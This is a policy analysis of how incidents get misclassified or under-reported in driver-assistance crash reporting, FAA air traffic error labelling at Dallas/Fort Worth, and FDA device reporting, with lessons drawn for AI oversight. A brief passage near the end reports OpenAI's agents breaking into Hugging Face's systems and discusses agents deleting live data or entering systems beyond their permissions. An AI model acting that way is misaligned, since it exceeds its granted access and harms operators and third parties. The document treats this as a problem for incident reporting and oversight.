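A system counts as engaged if it was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the crash through the end of the crash. NHTSA chose this window to allow for the time it takes to transfer control between car and driver, and for drivers who are unsure whether they or the car is in control.

Without the window, a company could often truthfully say that its system was off at the moment of impact. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) examined 16 crashes in which Teslas had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles, and found that Autopilot gave up control, on average, less than one second before the first impact. Being off by then does not exempt such a crash from the order, because Autopilot had been on within the previous 30 seconds.

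Since 2023 the definition has also covered failed attempts to switch a system on. If a driver presses the button, lets go of the wheel even though the system didn't start, and crashes, the company can't use the failed start as a reason to leave the crash out of its reports.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the industry's trade group, wants to cut the window to five seconds, which would match an international standard used in the EU. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 55 crashes in which drivers seem to have accidentally switched off Autopilot's steering by turning the wheel, while the cruise control stayed on. In 43 of them, the crash followed within five seconds. A five-second window could therefore miss up to 12 of the 55, and in those the driver may well have thought the car was still steering.

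The 30-second rule determines only whether a company must report a crash. The company can still blame the driver in its report, and it may be right, but it can't avoid reporting by blaming the driver. A provider might be able to avoid reporting by blaming the user under the European Commission's draft guidance on "unexpected" user errors.

The rule is objective, but applying it requires knowing whether the system was on, and the manufacturer usually holds that evidence. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, studied two fatal 2024 crashes involving Fords on BlueCruise. According to its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), investigators could not have established that BlueCruise was on without Ford's help, and Ford itself needed a special tool from a supplier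 to read one of the modules.

### "Driver misuse" and the Autopilot investigation

In January 2017 NHTSA closed its first investigation of Autopilot without finding a defect trend. It stressed that the system needed the driver's "continual and full attention". Seven years later NHTSA closed a second investigation. It again found many inattentive drivers, but concluded that Tesla's design was partly responsible.

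NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports the results of the second investigation, which began in August 2021 after a series of collisions with parked emergency vehicles. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes and excluded 489, mostly because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was not in use. In 211 of the remaining 467, the car hit something ahead that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard. In another 145, the car lost grip on a wet or slippery road, and in 111 it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autopilot's steering.

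There is plenty of evidence for "driver error" in these crashes. Investigators could estimate how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes, and in 59 of those it had been visible for at least five seconds. Among 135 drivers whose reactions the car had recorded, 82% braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

But many of these drivers were satisfying Autopilot's attention check, which relied mainly on detecting hands on the wheel. In all 11 emergency-scene crashes with enough data, the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel, and in nine it gave no alert about the driver's attention until the last minute. NHTSA wrote in 2022 that misuse does not rule out a defect, particularly if the design makes the misuse foreseeable. In 2024 it concluded that Tesla had combined a weak attention check with a system that encouraged confidence, and that this had led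 to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". Such misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, stating in its filing that Autopilot's controls may be insufficient to prevent misuse. The filing still recorded drivers' misuse, but as part of a defect. By the earlier test for a fair label, "driver error" was incomplete, because the mistake was foreseeable and a better design was available. NHTSA found that competitors' systems let drivers correct the steering without switching the system off, while Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then disengaged.

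NHTSA could not calculate a reliable crash rate per mile for Teslas on Autopilot because too many crashes were missing from Tesla's data. It therefore did not show that these cars crashed more often per mile than others.

### Crashes that reach the manufacturer late or not at all

Tesla's cars send crash data over the mobile network if there is a signal and the antenna survives. NHTSA found that, even then, Tesla received data mainly for crashes that set off an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or a similar device. Airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that American police record. NHTSA also found crashes with Autopilot engaged that the cars had not reported to Tesla.

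In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of crash reports that Tesla had filed several months or more after the crashes, although most were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla sent many of the reports in a single batch and others one at a time, and blamed a problem with its data collection that it said it had since fixed. *US probing delays in Tesla crash reports involving driver assistance systems* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that the audit is meant to find the cause and extent of the delays and check Tesla's remedy. NHTSA sent Tesla a formal request for information that September, but it does not appear to have published an outcome. A faulty data feed is a plausible explanation, and late reporting is different from relabeling, but anyone who used the public figures in the meantime was working with too few crashes.

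Other manufacturers may miss many more crashes than Tesla does. The NTSB counted 2,439 Level 2 crash reports from Tesla between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the total, and 35 from Ford. Ford learned of one of its two fatal crashes from an online forum nearly two weeks later, and of the other when the NTSB called after about a month. Its cars sent the company data on how BlueCruise was performing, but the data did not include airbag deployment. The NTSB concluded that crashes with Level 2 systems are probably under-reported, and recommended that new cars with these systems automatically notify their manufacturer of crashes.

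Nothing public suggests that Ford left airbags out of its data to avoid reporting, but the rule gives companies a reason not to find out about crashes. Consumer Reports (2026), the product-testing nonprofit, proposed that manufacturers technically able to monitor their cars be required to identify and report their crashes. NHTSA replied that its definition of notice already covers information from any source and left it unchanged, which does not address companies that receive no information at all.

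### The Benavides verdict

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot near Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the car's automatic speed control by pressing the accelerator. He accepted that he was at fault but said he had trusted Autopilot to brake for obstacles. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal.

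The jury could divide the fault between the driver and Tesla, so it did not have to choose between "driver error" and "system failure". It also had crash data that Tesla had told the families' lawyers for years it could not find. The car had sent the data to Tesla's servers within minutes of the collision. An expert working for the families recovered a copy from the car's Autopilot computer. Tesla then located the data on its own servers and said it had sincerely believed it did not have them. The families accused the company of hiding evidence.

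The crash happened two years before the Standing General Order, so the order did not require Tesla to report it. A similar crash today would be reportable regardless of which pedal the driver was pressing, because Autopilot was on and someone died. But the report would rely on the data the company could find, or said it could find, within five days.

### Cruise left out the worst part

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, throwing her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. Its software then wrongly registered a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

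Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day but did not mention the dragging, and left it out again in a follow-up report ten days after the crash. A review that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Staff had planned to play the video without describing what it showed, but poor internet connections interfered with some of the showings. The review did not find that employees had set out to mislead anyone.

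California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that October. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for its incomplete reports. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine in exchange for a deferred prosecution. These penalties were small for a company of its size, and losing the permits probably cost it far more.

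Cruise omitted the dragging from its report but did not relabel the crash. It promptly filed the event under the correct category, as a crash between an automated vehicle and a pedestrian. Relabeling would have meant putting the crash in the wrong category, for instance by claiming that a person had been driving the robotaxi, even if the report described the dragging accurately. A regulator can sometimes detect a wrong label by comparing it with the rest of the report, but to detect an omission it needs evidence from elsewhere, such as the car's video.

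### The manufacturers' objections

Manufacturers are right that some drivers ignore warnings. In the first of the two Ford crashes, in San Antonio, the car warned the driver twice that he was not watching the road, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. He looked ahead for only about one of the last five seconds. The NTSB attributed the crash to distraction and overreliance on the automation, but it also criticised Ford's monitoring system, which let a brief glance at the road reset the distraction timer.

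After the NTSB published its findings, Ford said in a statement carried by ArcaMax, a news site, that the investigation had found no quality defects and that alcohol was "a key factor in these incidents". That was fair for the second crash, in Philadelphia, where the Ford driver was impaired and was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. But in San Antonio, police found no sign that the Ford driver was intoxicated. The driver of the stationary car he hit was drunk, which the NTSB thought might have contributed to the crash, but Ford's statement would lead most readers to think the Ford driver had been drinking.

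Sometimes good evidence supports a finding of "driver error." Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a Texas crash in which a Tesla hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot. Such a crash is still reportable if Autopilot was on during the 30 seconds before it, and the report can explain that the driver overrode the system.

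The industry's best argument is that raw crash counts are misleading. A manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed crash data will report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, and NHTSA does not require companies to report how many miles their cars have driven. Tesla's total is about 70 times Ford's, but that does not mean Autopilot is 70 times as dangerous. NHTSA gives a similar warning on its website.

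The Alliance for Automotive Innovation proposes ending Level 2 reporting, citing this argument and the cost of checking every crash a company hears about. It says NHTSA would still get enough information from other reports and drivers' complaints. But 510 of the 956 crashes in the Autopilot investigation came from reports under the order, and complaints to NHTSA were the source of only two of Ford's 35 reports. Better telemetry and mileage figures would make the counts fairer without losing those cases.

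### What redaction hides

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but a company may ask it to keep three fields confidential: the version of the system, whether the car was in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. This can be justified, since a narrative may reveal how a car's software weighs different hazards. Consumer Reports accepts that some trade secrets deserve protection but argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely count as confidential.

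Companies are supposed to bracket only the words they want kept confidential and to send a letter justifying the request. NHTSA withholds those words until its chief counsel decides whether they qualify, so even a weak claim can keep a narrative hidden temporarily. Through 2025, Tesla routinely marked its narratives confidential, while its robotaxi competitor Waymo published detailed ones.

Outsiders can still see the company, the car model, the month, the type of system engaged and what the car hit in a redacted report, so they can count crashes and look for patterns. But they usually can't check a company's explanation of a crash. If a company attributes a crash to the driver, the facts that would support or contradict this, such as whether the car gave a warning and who braked, are mostly in the redacted narrative. Police reports and lawsuits can fill some of the gap, but only for crashes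 that produced them.

NHTSA can read the full text, but the company wrote it. When investigators reviewed the 510 Autopilot crashes reported under the order, they relied mainly on Tesla's narratives and had video and data logs for only some of the crashes. Where these were missing, they rated their confidence in their conclusions based on what evidence Tesla said it held. In 2026, several commenters on the order asked for independent verification of the reports. NHTSA declined because checking each report first would delay the report, and said it already compares reports with police records, news stories and complaints. Those comparisons can reveal crashes that a company failed to report, but they are less likely to show that its account of a reported crash is wrong.

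## What did aviation learn from misclassified errors?

NHTSA depends largely on what carmakers tell it about a crash, but air traffic control produces radar and voice recordings of almost everything that happens. In one of the best-documented cases of relabeling, federal investigators used these recordings in 2008 to show that managers in Texas had repeatedly filed controllers' mistakes under milder names.

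### How managers reclassified errors at Dallas/Fort Worth

The managers ran the Terminal Radar Approach Control (TRACON) facility for Dallas/Fort Worth (DFW) International Airport, which guides aircraft within about 40 miles of the runways. Its controllers generally had to keep aircraft at least 3 miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. If two aircraft seemed to have come closer than that, the facility's own managers investigated and chose a label for the event.

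| Label | Meaning | Who reviewed it | Counted as a controller's error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational error | A controller let aircraft come too close together | The facility's senior managers, then regional and national air traffic offices | Yes |
| Pilot deviation | A pilot broke a flying rule | The facility's senior managers, then the FAA inspectors who oversee pilots | No |
| Non-event | The aircraft kept the required distance | The facility's quality assurance manager | No |

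The mildest label therefore got the least review, although in Kaplow and Shavell's model an authority should check the mildest reports most often.

*Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2008), a report by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, identified 62 misclassified events between November 2005 and July 2007. Managers had labeled 39 of them pilot deviations and 23 non-events. Investigators found that 52 were operational errors and 10 were operational deviations, in which an aircraft enters another controller's airspace without proper coordination. Both are the controller's fault, though The Washington Times (2008) described the 10 operational deviations as pilot mistakes. In some of the 39 events labeled pilot deviations, a pilot had also broken a rule, so the label was accurate but left out the controller's error.

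Fifteen of the 52 errors fell into the two most serious categories. In one of them, in February 2006, a controller let an aircraft depart from a nearby airfield while another was flying close by. The two aircraft came within 100 feet vertically and about a mile horizontally, and managers recorded the event as a pilot deviation.

The facility had three radar sensors, whose measurements could differ by as much as 300 feet. Managers often chose a sensor that showed enough separation and ignored the one that fed the controller's own screen. They also closed some cases on the grounds that controllers and pilots had coordinated before the aircraft came too close, when recordings showed they had done so afterwards. Two managers told investigators they believed their job was to find a way, within the rules, to avoid blaming the controller. Regional FAA safety staff had warned the facility that some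 of the events it labeled pilot deviations were obviously operational errors, but its managers ignored the warning.

DFW's misclassification rate was also far above that of other facilities. Between March and mid-July 2007, 8 of its 32 pilot deviations (25%) should have been classified as operational errors, compared with 14 of 533 (about 3%) at other TRACONs. At that 3% rate, DFW would have had about one. A later audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General, *FAA's Process for Reporting and Investigating Operational Errors* (2009), examined 372 events at 13 other facilities and found only three misclassified. It estimated that the rest of the country misclassified between one and seven pilot deviations in a year. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the 14 that the same office had found in less than five months, but DFW is an outlier on either figure.

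The DOT Office of Inspector General concluded that the misclassification was intentional, and that the only alternative explanation was negligence or incompetence. It could not establish a specific motive. The case proves that errors were relabeled, very probably deliberately, but the evidence that managers did it because the consequences were lighter is circumstantial.

### The number that managers watched

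The FAA used operational errors as a national measure of safety and set goals for reducing the serious ones. It had no such goal for pilot deviations in the air and did not rate their severity. A manager who reclassified an operational error as a pilot deviation improved the official figures without making anyone safer.

The FAA also learned less from events in the second category. In July 2007, two regional jets near Atlanta came within about 3,300 feet of each other at the same altitude after a pilot flew in the wrong direction. Because this was a pilot deviation, nobody rated its severity or checked whether similar events were happening elsewhere. When auditors applied the controllers' scale to 478 pilot deviations, they estimated that a third would have counted as serious.

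Some evidence suggests that the error count affected managers personally. One supervisor said the facility's former manager had told him that his performance ratings depended on the number of operational errors and staff grievances. In August 2007 the FAA named DFW the region's best large TRACON, an award that used the error count as one criterion. The FAA later withdrew the award, according to *Special Counsel's Report Substantiates Cover-up of Operational Errors* (2008), an announcement by the U.S. Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblowers' disclosures.

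Pay is a less likely motive. Raises depended on the whole FAA meeting at least 27 of 30 targets. Only one of those targets concerned operational errors, and DFW was one of more than 125 TRACONs. An earlier trial gave controllers four hours off if the facility went 90 days without an error, but it ended after a year, and investigators did not consider it an important factor.

The wrong labels also harmed some pilots. At least three received letters of warning or correction over events that managers had misclassified.

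### From under-reporting to relabeling

An earlier case at DFW began in 2002, when Anne Whiteman, who worked there in air traffic control, complained to government hotlines about three unreported errors. An FAA investigator confirmed two of them but treated them as separate incidents and missed the practice that connected them. In 2004 Whiteman took the matter to the Office of Special Counsel, which had it investigated.

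The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2005) reports that for about seven years, supervisors who suspected an error asked the controllers whether they had kept the aircraft apart. If the controllers said yes, the supervisors closed the case. They could replay the radar and voice recordings only if a controller admitted that there might have been an error. Under a written order from 2000, staff were "IN NO CASE" to use the recordings before someone had declared an error.

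The facility reported two operational errors in the nearly six months before it dropped this rule in June 2004, and 36 in the six months after.

This was mainly under-reporting, because the facility avoided finding out whether an error had occurred. After the 2005 report, managers reviewed the recordings as required, but then misclassified many of the errors. The change fits the earlier model, in which a milder label becomes the facility's best option once the chance of discovery makes silence too risky. Investigators had closed one way of keeping errors out of the count, but the same facility still chose how to classify them.

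Whiteman, another anonymous employee, and a retired controller named Don Craig raised the new allegations. Investigators confirmed all 12 of the misclassified events that Whiteman and the anonymous employee had identified, and found another 50. They could not substantiate Craig's separate claim that supervisors had failed to investigate five events, although one of the five was also misclassified.

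Whiteman said that her superiors had retaliated against her for speaking up and that colleagues had harassed her. FAA officials told The Washington Times that other controllers had threatened her and that one had reportedly tried to run her off the road.

### Why the FAA missed the second round

After the 2005 report, the FAA promised two years of unannounced inspections at DFW. Its safety office made the last one in June 2005. After that, its staff sampled radar data from Washington and Boston and asked DFW to assess itself. Nobody verified DFW's report of "100% compliance".

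In March 2007, four months before the second investigation began, FAA evaluators audited DFW and called its process for reviewing incidents "commendable". That process had produced 23 of the 62 wrong labels. The facility's quality assurance manager was supposed to be an internal check, but the managers whose error count was at stake supervised that person and wrote their performance evaluation.

The FAA's pilot inspectors could have caught the 39 false or incomplete pilot deviations. But if the pilot's airline belonged to a confidential reporting programme, the inspectors assumed that the facility was right and passed the case to the programme. When the programme's reviewers decided that the pilot had not caused the event, they dropped the case, and nobody sent it back to DFW to ask who had.

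The evidence might also no longer exist by the time an inspector doubted a label. TRACONs kept radar data for 45 days and the centres that handle high-altitude traffic kept it for 15, but pilot inspectors had 90 days to finish an investigation.

Officials disagreed about whether anyone in Washington encouraged the practice. Scott Bloch, who led the Office of Special Counsel, blamed a culture of cover-up and said it could not have existed without support from the agency's leadership. The Inspector General's investigators found no evidence of such support, and the low rates at other facilities support their finding.

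### Taking the decision away from the facility

In April 2008 the FAA announced three changes: managers would no longer decide who was to blame for errors at their own facilities, software would detect when aircraft came too close together, and controllers could report their own mistakes without being punished. Each change took years or worked only partly.

The FAA moved investigations to three regional offices in January 2012. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) reports that these offices had 16 investigators, while at least 300 people had previously done the work part-time at the facilities. Managers at 15 of the 25 facilities that auditors visited worried that the regions lacked staff or did not know local procedures well enough, which is the main drawback of taking a decision away from the people closest to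 it.

The high-altitude centres had long used automatic detection, which led them to report more errors. In 2003 the 20 centres with such a system reported 684 errors, while the 504 towers and TRACONs, which handled about three times as much traffic, reported 501. The Traffic Analysis and Review Program, the new software for TRACONs, can measure distances to a hundredth of a mile, but it produced more alerts than the FAA could handle. In 2013 staff investigated only those in which aircraft had kept less than 70% of the required distance, and the FAA expected a full review to add 600 to 900 reports a day.

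The Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP), which collects reports from controllers themselves, started in July 2008. Reports go to a committee with one member each from air traffic management, the controllers' union and the FAA's safety oversight service. If the committee accepts a report by consensus, the FAA cannot discipline the controller. The programme excludes gross negligence and illegal acts.

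Controllers and other staff had filed more than 41,000 reports by the end of 2011. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Long Term Success of ATSAP Will Require Improvements in Oversight* (2012), about half of the reports of specific events described events missing from the FAA's official database. Committees did not verify these reports with the facility, because that might have revealed who filed them. The FAA therefore learned of thousands of events it would probably have missed, but it could not be sure the accounts were accurate.

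Auditors also warned that controllers might come to see ATSAP as an "amnesty program". One committee had accepted a report about a controller watching a video player on duty, which the auditors considered misconduct.

### When a higher count is good news

While the FAA was still introducing these changes, the national count of operational errors rose by 53%, from 1,234 in the 2009 fiscal year to 1,887 in 2010. The FAA attributed the rise mainly to better reporting, especially through ATSAP. The jump at DFW in 2004, from two errors to 36, shows that better reporting can raise the count, since the main change there was that staff had started using the recordings. Similarly, when the FAA stopped warning facilities which radar data it would audit, their monthly audits went from finding no errors in six months to finding 10 in three.

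But better reporting can't explain the whole national rise. Scovel (2011), then the department's Inspector General, told Congress that the causes were not fully known. Two years later, the DOT Office of Inspector General reported that errors had also risen by 39%, from 353 to 489, at the high-altitude centres, where automatic detection had been in place for years. That suggested controllers really were making more errors. Another 147 errors came from Southern California, where the FAA had withdrawn permission for a type of close landing and reclassified past landings as errors.

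Excluding those 147 landings, the count at towers and TRACONs rose by about 42%, only slightly more than at the centres. So most of the rise may have been real, although stricter rules on checking pilots' replies could have raised the count everywhere. ATSAP is also an odd explanation for the rise in the official count, because half of its event reports described events missing from the official database.

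The following year's count was almost unchanged at 1,895, but it also depended on how events were classified. Controllers at Charlotte had allowed 157 take-offs and landings on a runway while part of a disabled airliner intruded on its protected area. Senior FAA officials reclassified these from runway incursions to non-events because they judged that safety had not suffered. With the 157 included, the count would have risen by about 9% from the previous year.

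A rise in reported incidents can bring criticism even when it reflects better reporting. The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Incident Reporting Systems*, a study of the FAA's air traffic organisation, found that better data collection at first alarmed people outside the organisation. An agency that expects this reaction has a reason not to improve its reporting.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

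The United States also has an older and much larger confidential system, which grew out of a crash. In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

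The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975 but soon asked NASA to run it, because pilots were more likely to confide in an agency that could not punish them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has operated since April 1976. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the procedure:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a report, with their name and contact details on a separate strip.
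2. NASA screens the report. It forwards accounts of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accounts of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the reporter's identity attached.
3. For other reports, NASA staff may contact the reporter with questions. They then stamp the strip with the time, return it as a receipt and keep no copy.
4. Analysts delete anything that could identify the reporter or the other people involved.
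5. NASA alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards, and publishes selected reports and findings.

The receipt can protect the reporter from a penalty. The FAA may still use evidence from other sources to find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold: the violation was inadvertent; it involved no crime, accident or lack of competence; the pilot had no violation in an FAA enforcement case in the previous five years; and the pilot sent the report within 10 days.

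Under these rules, a pilot benefits from filing a report promptly, whatever cause they give. Someone who broke a rule deliberately still has a reason to call it a mistake, but the FAA can judge whether it was deliberate if it has other evidence.

ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, but it probably would not have exposed the managers at DFW. Its analysts remove identifying details from reports, so the FAA cannot easily match a report to an official record and see whether a facility mislabeled the event.

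The FAA is still extending this kind of protection. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes an order the agency issued in October 2026 to shield certain safety information that industry groups share voluntarily.

### Just culture in European law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) combines mandatory and voluntary reporting in one law. According to EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, a companion regulation lists the occurrences that people must report, including aircraft coming closer together than the minimum distance, whoever was at fault. A facility in DFW's position would have had to report such an event even if it blamed the pilot, though it could still have called it a non-event.

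The regulation also requires a just culture, in which employers and authorities generally may not punish people for honest mistakes they report. This protection does not cover wilful misconduct or a severe and obvious disregard of risk that seriously endangers safety, and national criminal law still applies.

In practice, people disagree about which errors count as honest mistakes. The European Commission found that the regulation had led to more and better reports, but that the just culture rules had been hard to implement. The American committees that review controllers' reports had so much trouble agreeing on what counted as "gross negligence" that the FAA and the union added a second test, whether the controller had "knowingly introduced an unacceptable level of risk". Auditors thought the new test was just as subjective.

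Aviation also separates accident investigation from blame, using investigators who have no equivalent in AI. Under international rules, they look for causes in order to prevent future accidents, and courts and regulators decide separately who should pay or lose a licence. American law keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, so a company has less to fear from helping investigators reach accurate conclusions.

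### What AI lacks

DFW's managers could choose between radar sensors, but they could not change what the sensors had recorded. An AI company usually controls what its system logs, how long it keeps the logs and who may see them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months but does not specify fields for an agent's tool calls, changes to its memory or tasks it delegates. Six months is much longer than DFW's 45 days, but a log that omits tool calls may not show whether a person or an agent deleted a database.

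Sometimes an outsider has a separate record of the incident, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. But if an agent damages only its operator's systems, there may be no independent evidence comparable to radar data.

Pilots have a personal reason to report hazards, because the next crash could kill them. Controllers and their managers do not share that danger, which may be one reason the problem at DFW arose on the ground. Most AI developers are in the controllers' position, because the people at risk are users and strangers, who often can't tell that an AI system was involved and don't have its logs.

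Limited immunity is also a weaker incentive to report in AI. A pilot who files with NASA may avoid losing a licence, but software engineers generally don't have one. They are more likely to fear losing their jobs, while their employers fear lawsuits, and an ASRS receipt would prevent neither. A comparable scheme for AI would have to protect employees from their employers, as the European regulation does, and it still wouldn't change the company's liability.

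Aviation also has much more standardised measures of error. Three miles means the same thing at every TRACON, so investigators could show that an incident labelled a non-event had broken the separation rule. AI has no agreed threshold between acceptable behaviour and misalignment, and Pustozerova and colleagues found no reporting standard for security incidents involving AI agents. They also warn that there may be no single true account of such an incident, because people and agents interact in complicated ways.

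But some AI events are nearly as easy to define as a loss of separation. Software could flag every case in which an agent deletes live data or enters a system outside its permissions, before anyone decides whose fault it was. A company would still need enough people to read the alerts, and their performance ratings should not depend on how few alerts there are.

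## What does medical device reporting show about choosing a category?

Under US medical device law, a manufacturer must report a patient's death even if it blames a nurse, which removes much of the advantage of the "user error" label. But the manufacturer also chooses the report's category, and researchers have found thousands of deaths filed under less serious categories.

### The rule and its user-error clause

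The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) sets out who must report. This includes "user facilities", a term that covers hospitals and nursing homes but not doctors' offices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
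|---|---|---|---|
| User facility | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| User facility | Serious injury | Manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 days |
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | FDA | 30 days |
| Manufacturer | Event that needs a remedy to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | FDA | 5 working days |

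A manufacturer must report a malfunction if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. The rule therefore covers some near misses, unlike Article 73 of the EU's AI Act.

A death or serious injury is reportable if a device may have "caused or contributed" to it. Section 803.3 defines this to include any case in which the device may have been a factor and lists six possible reasons: failure, malfunction, poor design, manufacture, labeling and user error.

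Suppose a nurse sets an infusion pump to 50 millilitres an hour instead of 5, and the patient dies. Under US rules, the manufacturer has to report the death even if the pump worked perfectly. EU device law is narrower and covers user error only when it has ergonomic causes. The European Commission's draft guidance on the AI Act might let a provider leave such a death unreported.

The clause preserves evidence that a single case can't provide. One wrong setting may be carelessness, but if 40 hospitals report the same slip on the same pump, the keypad probably needs a redesign. Nobody could see that pattern if each hospital had blamed user error and filed no report.

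The rule also gives companies less reason to avoid honest reports. A report is not necessarily an admission that the device or the company's staff contributed to the event, and the company may still deny that they did.

### What a manufacturer can still decide

The user-error clause doesn't cover near misses, which are reportable only if the device malfunctioned. The rule defines a malfunction as a failure to meet the device's performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. If the nurse notices the wrong setting in time, the manufacturer can say that the pump worked as the nurse had set it and file no report.

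A company also doesn't have to report a death or injury if it has information that would lead a person qualified to make a medical judgement to reasonably conclude that the device did not cause or contribute to it. Qualified people include doctors, nurses, biomedical engineers and risk managers, and the provision doesn't require them to be independent of the company.

However, the company must keep a record of how it reached that decision. A manufacturer must keep the file for two years or the expected life of the device, whichever is longer, and FDA staff may inspect and copy it. The AI laws of the EU, California and New York contain no comparable duty to document decisions not to report. The device rule's weakness is that these files stay with the company until an inspector asks for them.

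The manufacturer is also the first to judge the cause. The current rule, *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* (in eCFR, the government's online copy), makes the manufacturer responsible for investigating each event. Manufacturers file more than 95% of the reports in MAUDE, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive.

### Deaths in other categories

Whoever files a report classifies the event as a death, an injury, a malfunction or something else. *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (Lalani et al., 2021) compared these classifications with the text of the reports. The study used a language-processing program to search MAUDE reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for terms such as "patient expired". The program identified 290,141 reports of a serious injury or death. Reporters had classified 52.1%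 of them as deaths. The rest were classified as injuries, malfunctions or other events, or had no classification.

The researchers then read 1,000 randomly chosen reports from those not classified as deaths. The patient had died in 23% of them. If that rate holds for the whole group, about 31,552 reports of deaths were filed in other categories, or 17% of all the deaths.

The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) wrote that 23% of reports about patients who died had gone into another category. The correct figure is 17%, though the two percentages are easy to confuse.

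Some of these reports were probably in the right category. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* explains that a report mentioning a death should be classified as a death only if the reporter believes the device was, or may have been, a factor. Many people with implanted devices are very ill, and devices that help a failing heart pump accounted for 13.3% of the reports the program identified. A patient whose heart pump needed a new battery, for example, may have died a month later of something unrelated.

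However, Lalani and colleagues note that the FDA also wants a report classified as a death when the cause of death is unknown. A manufacturer therefore can't choose a milder category just because nobody established why the patient died. The 17% includes both defensible and wrong classifications, and it leaves out deaths that reporters described in words the program didn't search for.

The FDA disagrees with Lalani and colleagues about how much the category matters. The researchers say the FDA routinely reviews all reports classified as deaths but not all those classified as injuries or malfunctions. The FDA told MedTech Dive that it reviews every report. Madris Kinard, a co-author of the study and former FDA official, said the agency was receiving about 150,000 device reports a month in 2021, up from about 65,000 in 2014. At that volume, the FDA could hardly investigate each malfunction in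 depth, even if somebody looks at every report. Kinard also runs the company that developed the search software, and so has a commercial interest in the problem.

### Late reports

A report can also be in the right category but arrive too late to be much use. Everhart and colleagues examined 4,432,548 manufacturer reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. They compared the date each manufacturer said it learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

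According to *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, a summary by the journal's publisher, BMJ Group, manufacturers filed 71% of the reports within the 30 days allowed, 4.5% between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1% after more than 180 days. The remaining 15.5% had missing or invalid dates.

According to the opening of the summary, manufacturers failed to submit over 1.2 million reports by the deadline. More than half of those reports lack usable dates, so some may have been on time. About 600,000 were demonstrably late.

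| Type of event | Reports | Known to be late | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |

Three manufacturers filed 54.8% of the late reports, and 13 devices accounted for more than half. But Medical Device Network, another trade site, reports that the average manufacturer filed 23.4% of its reports late, well above the share for the database as a whole. Many companies with few reports must therefore have filed a large proportion of them late.

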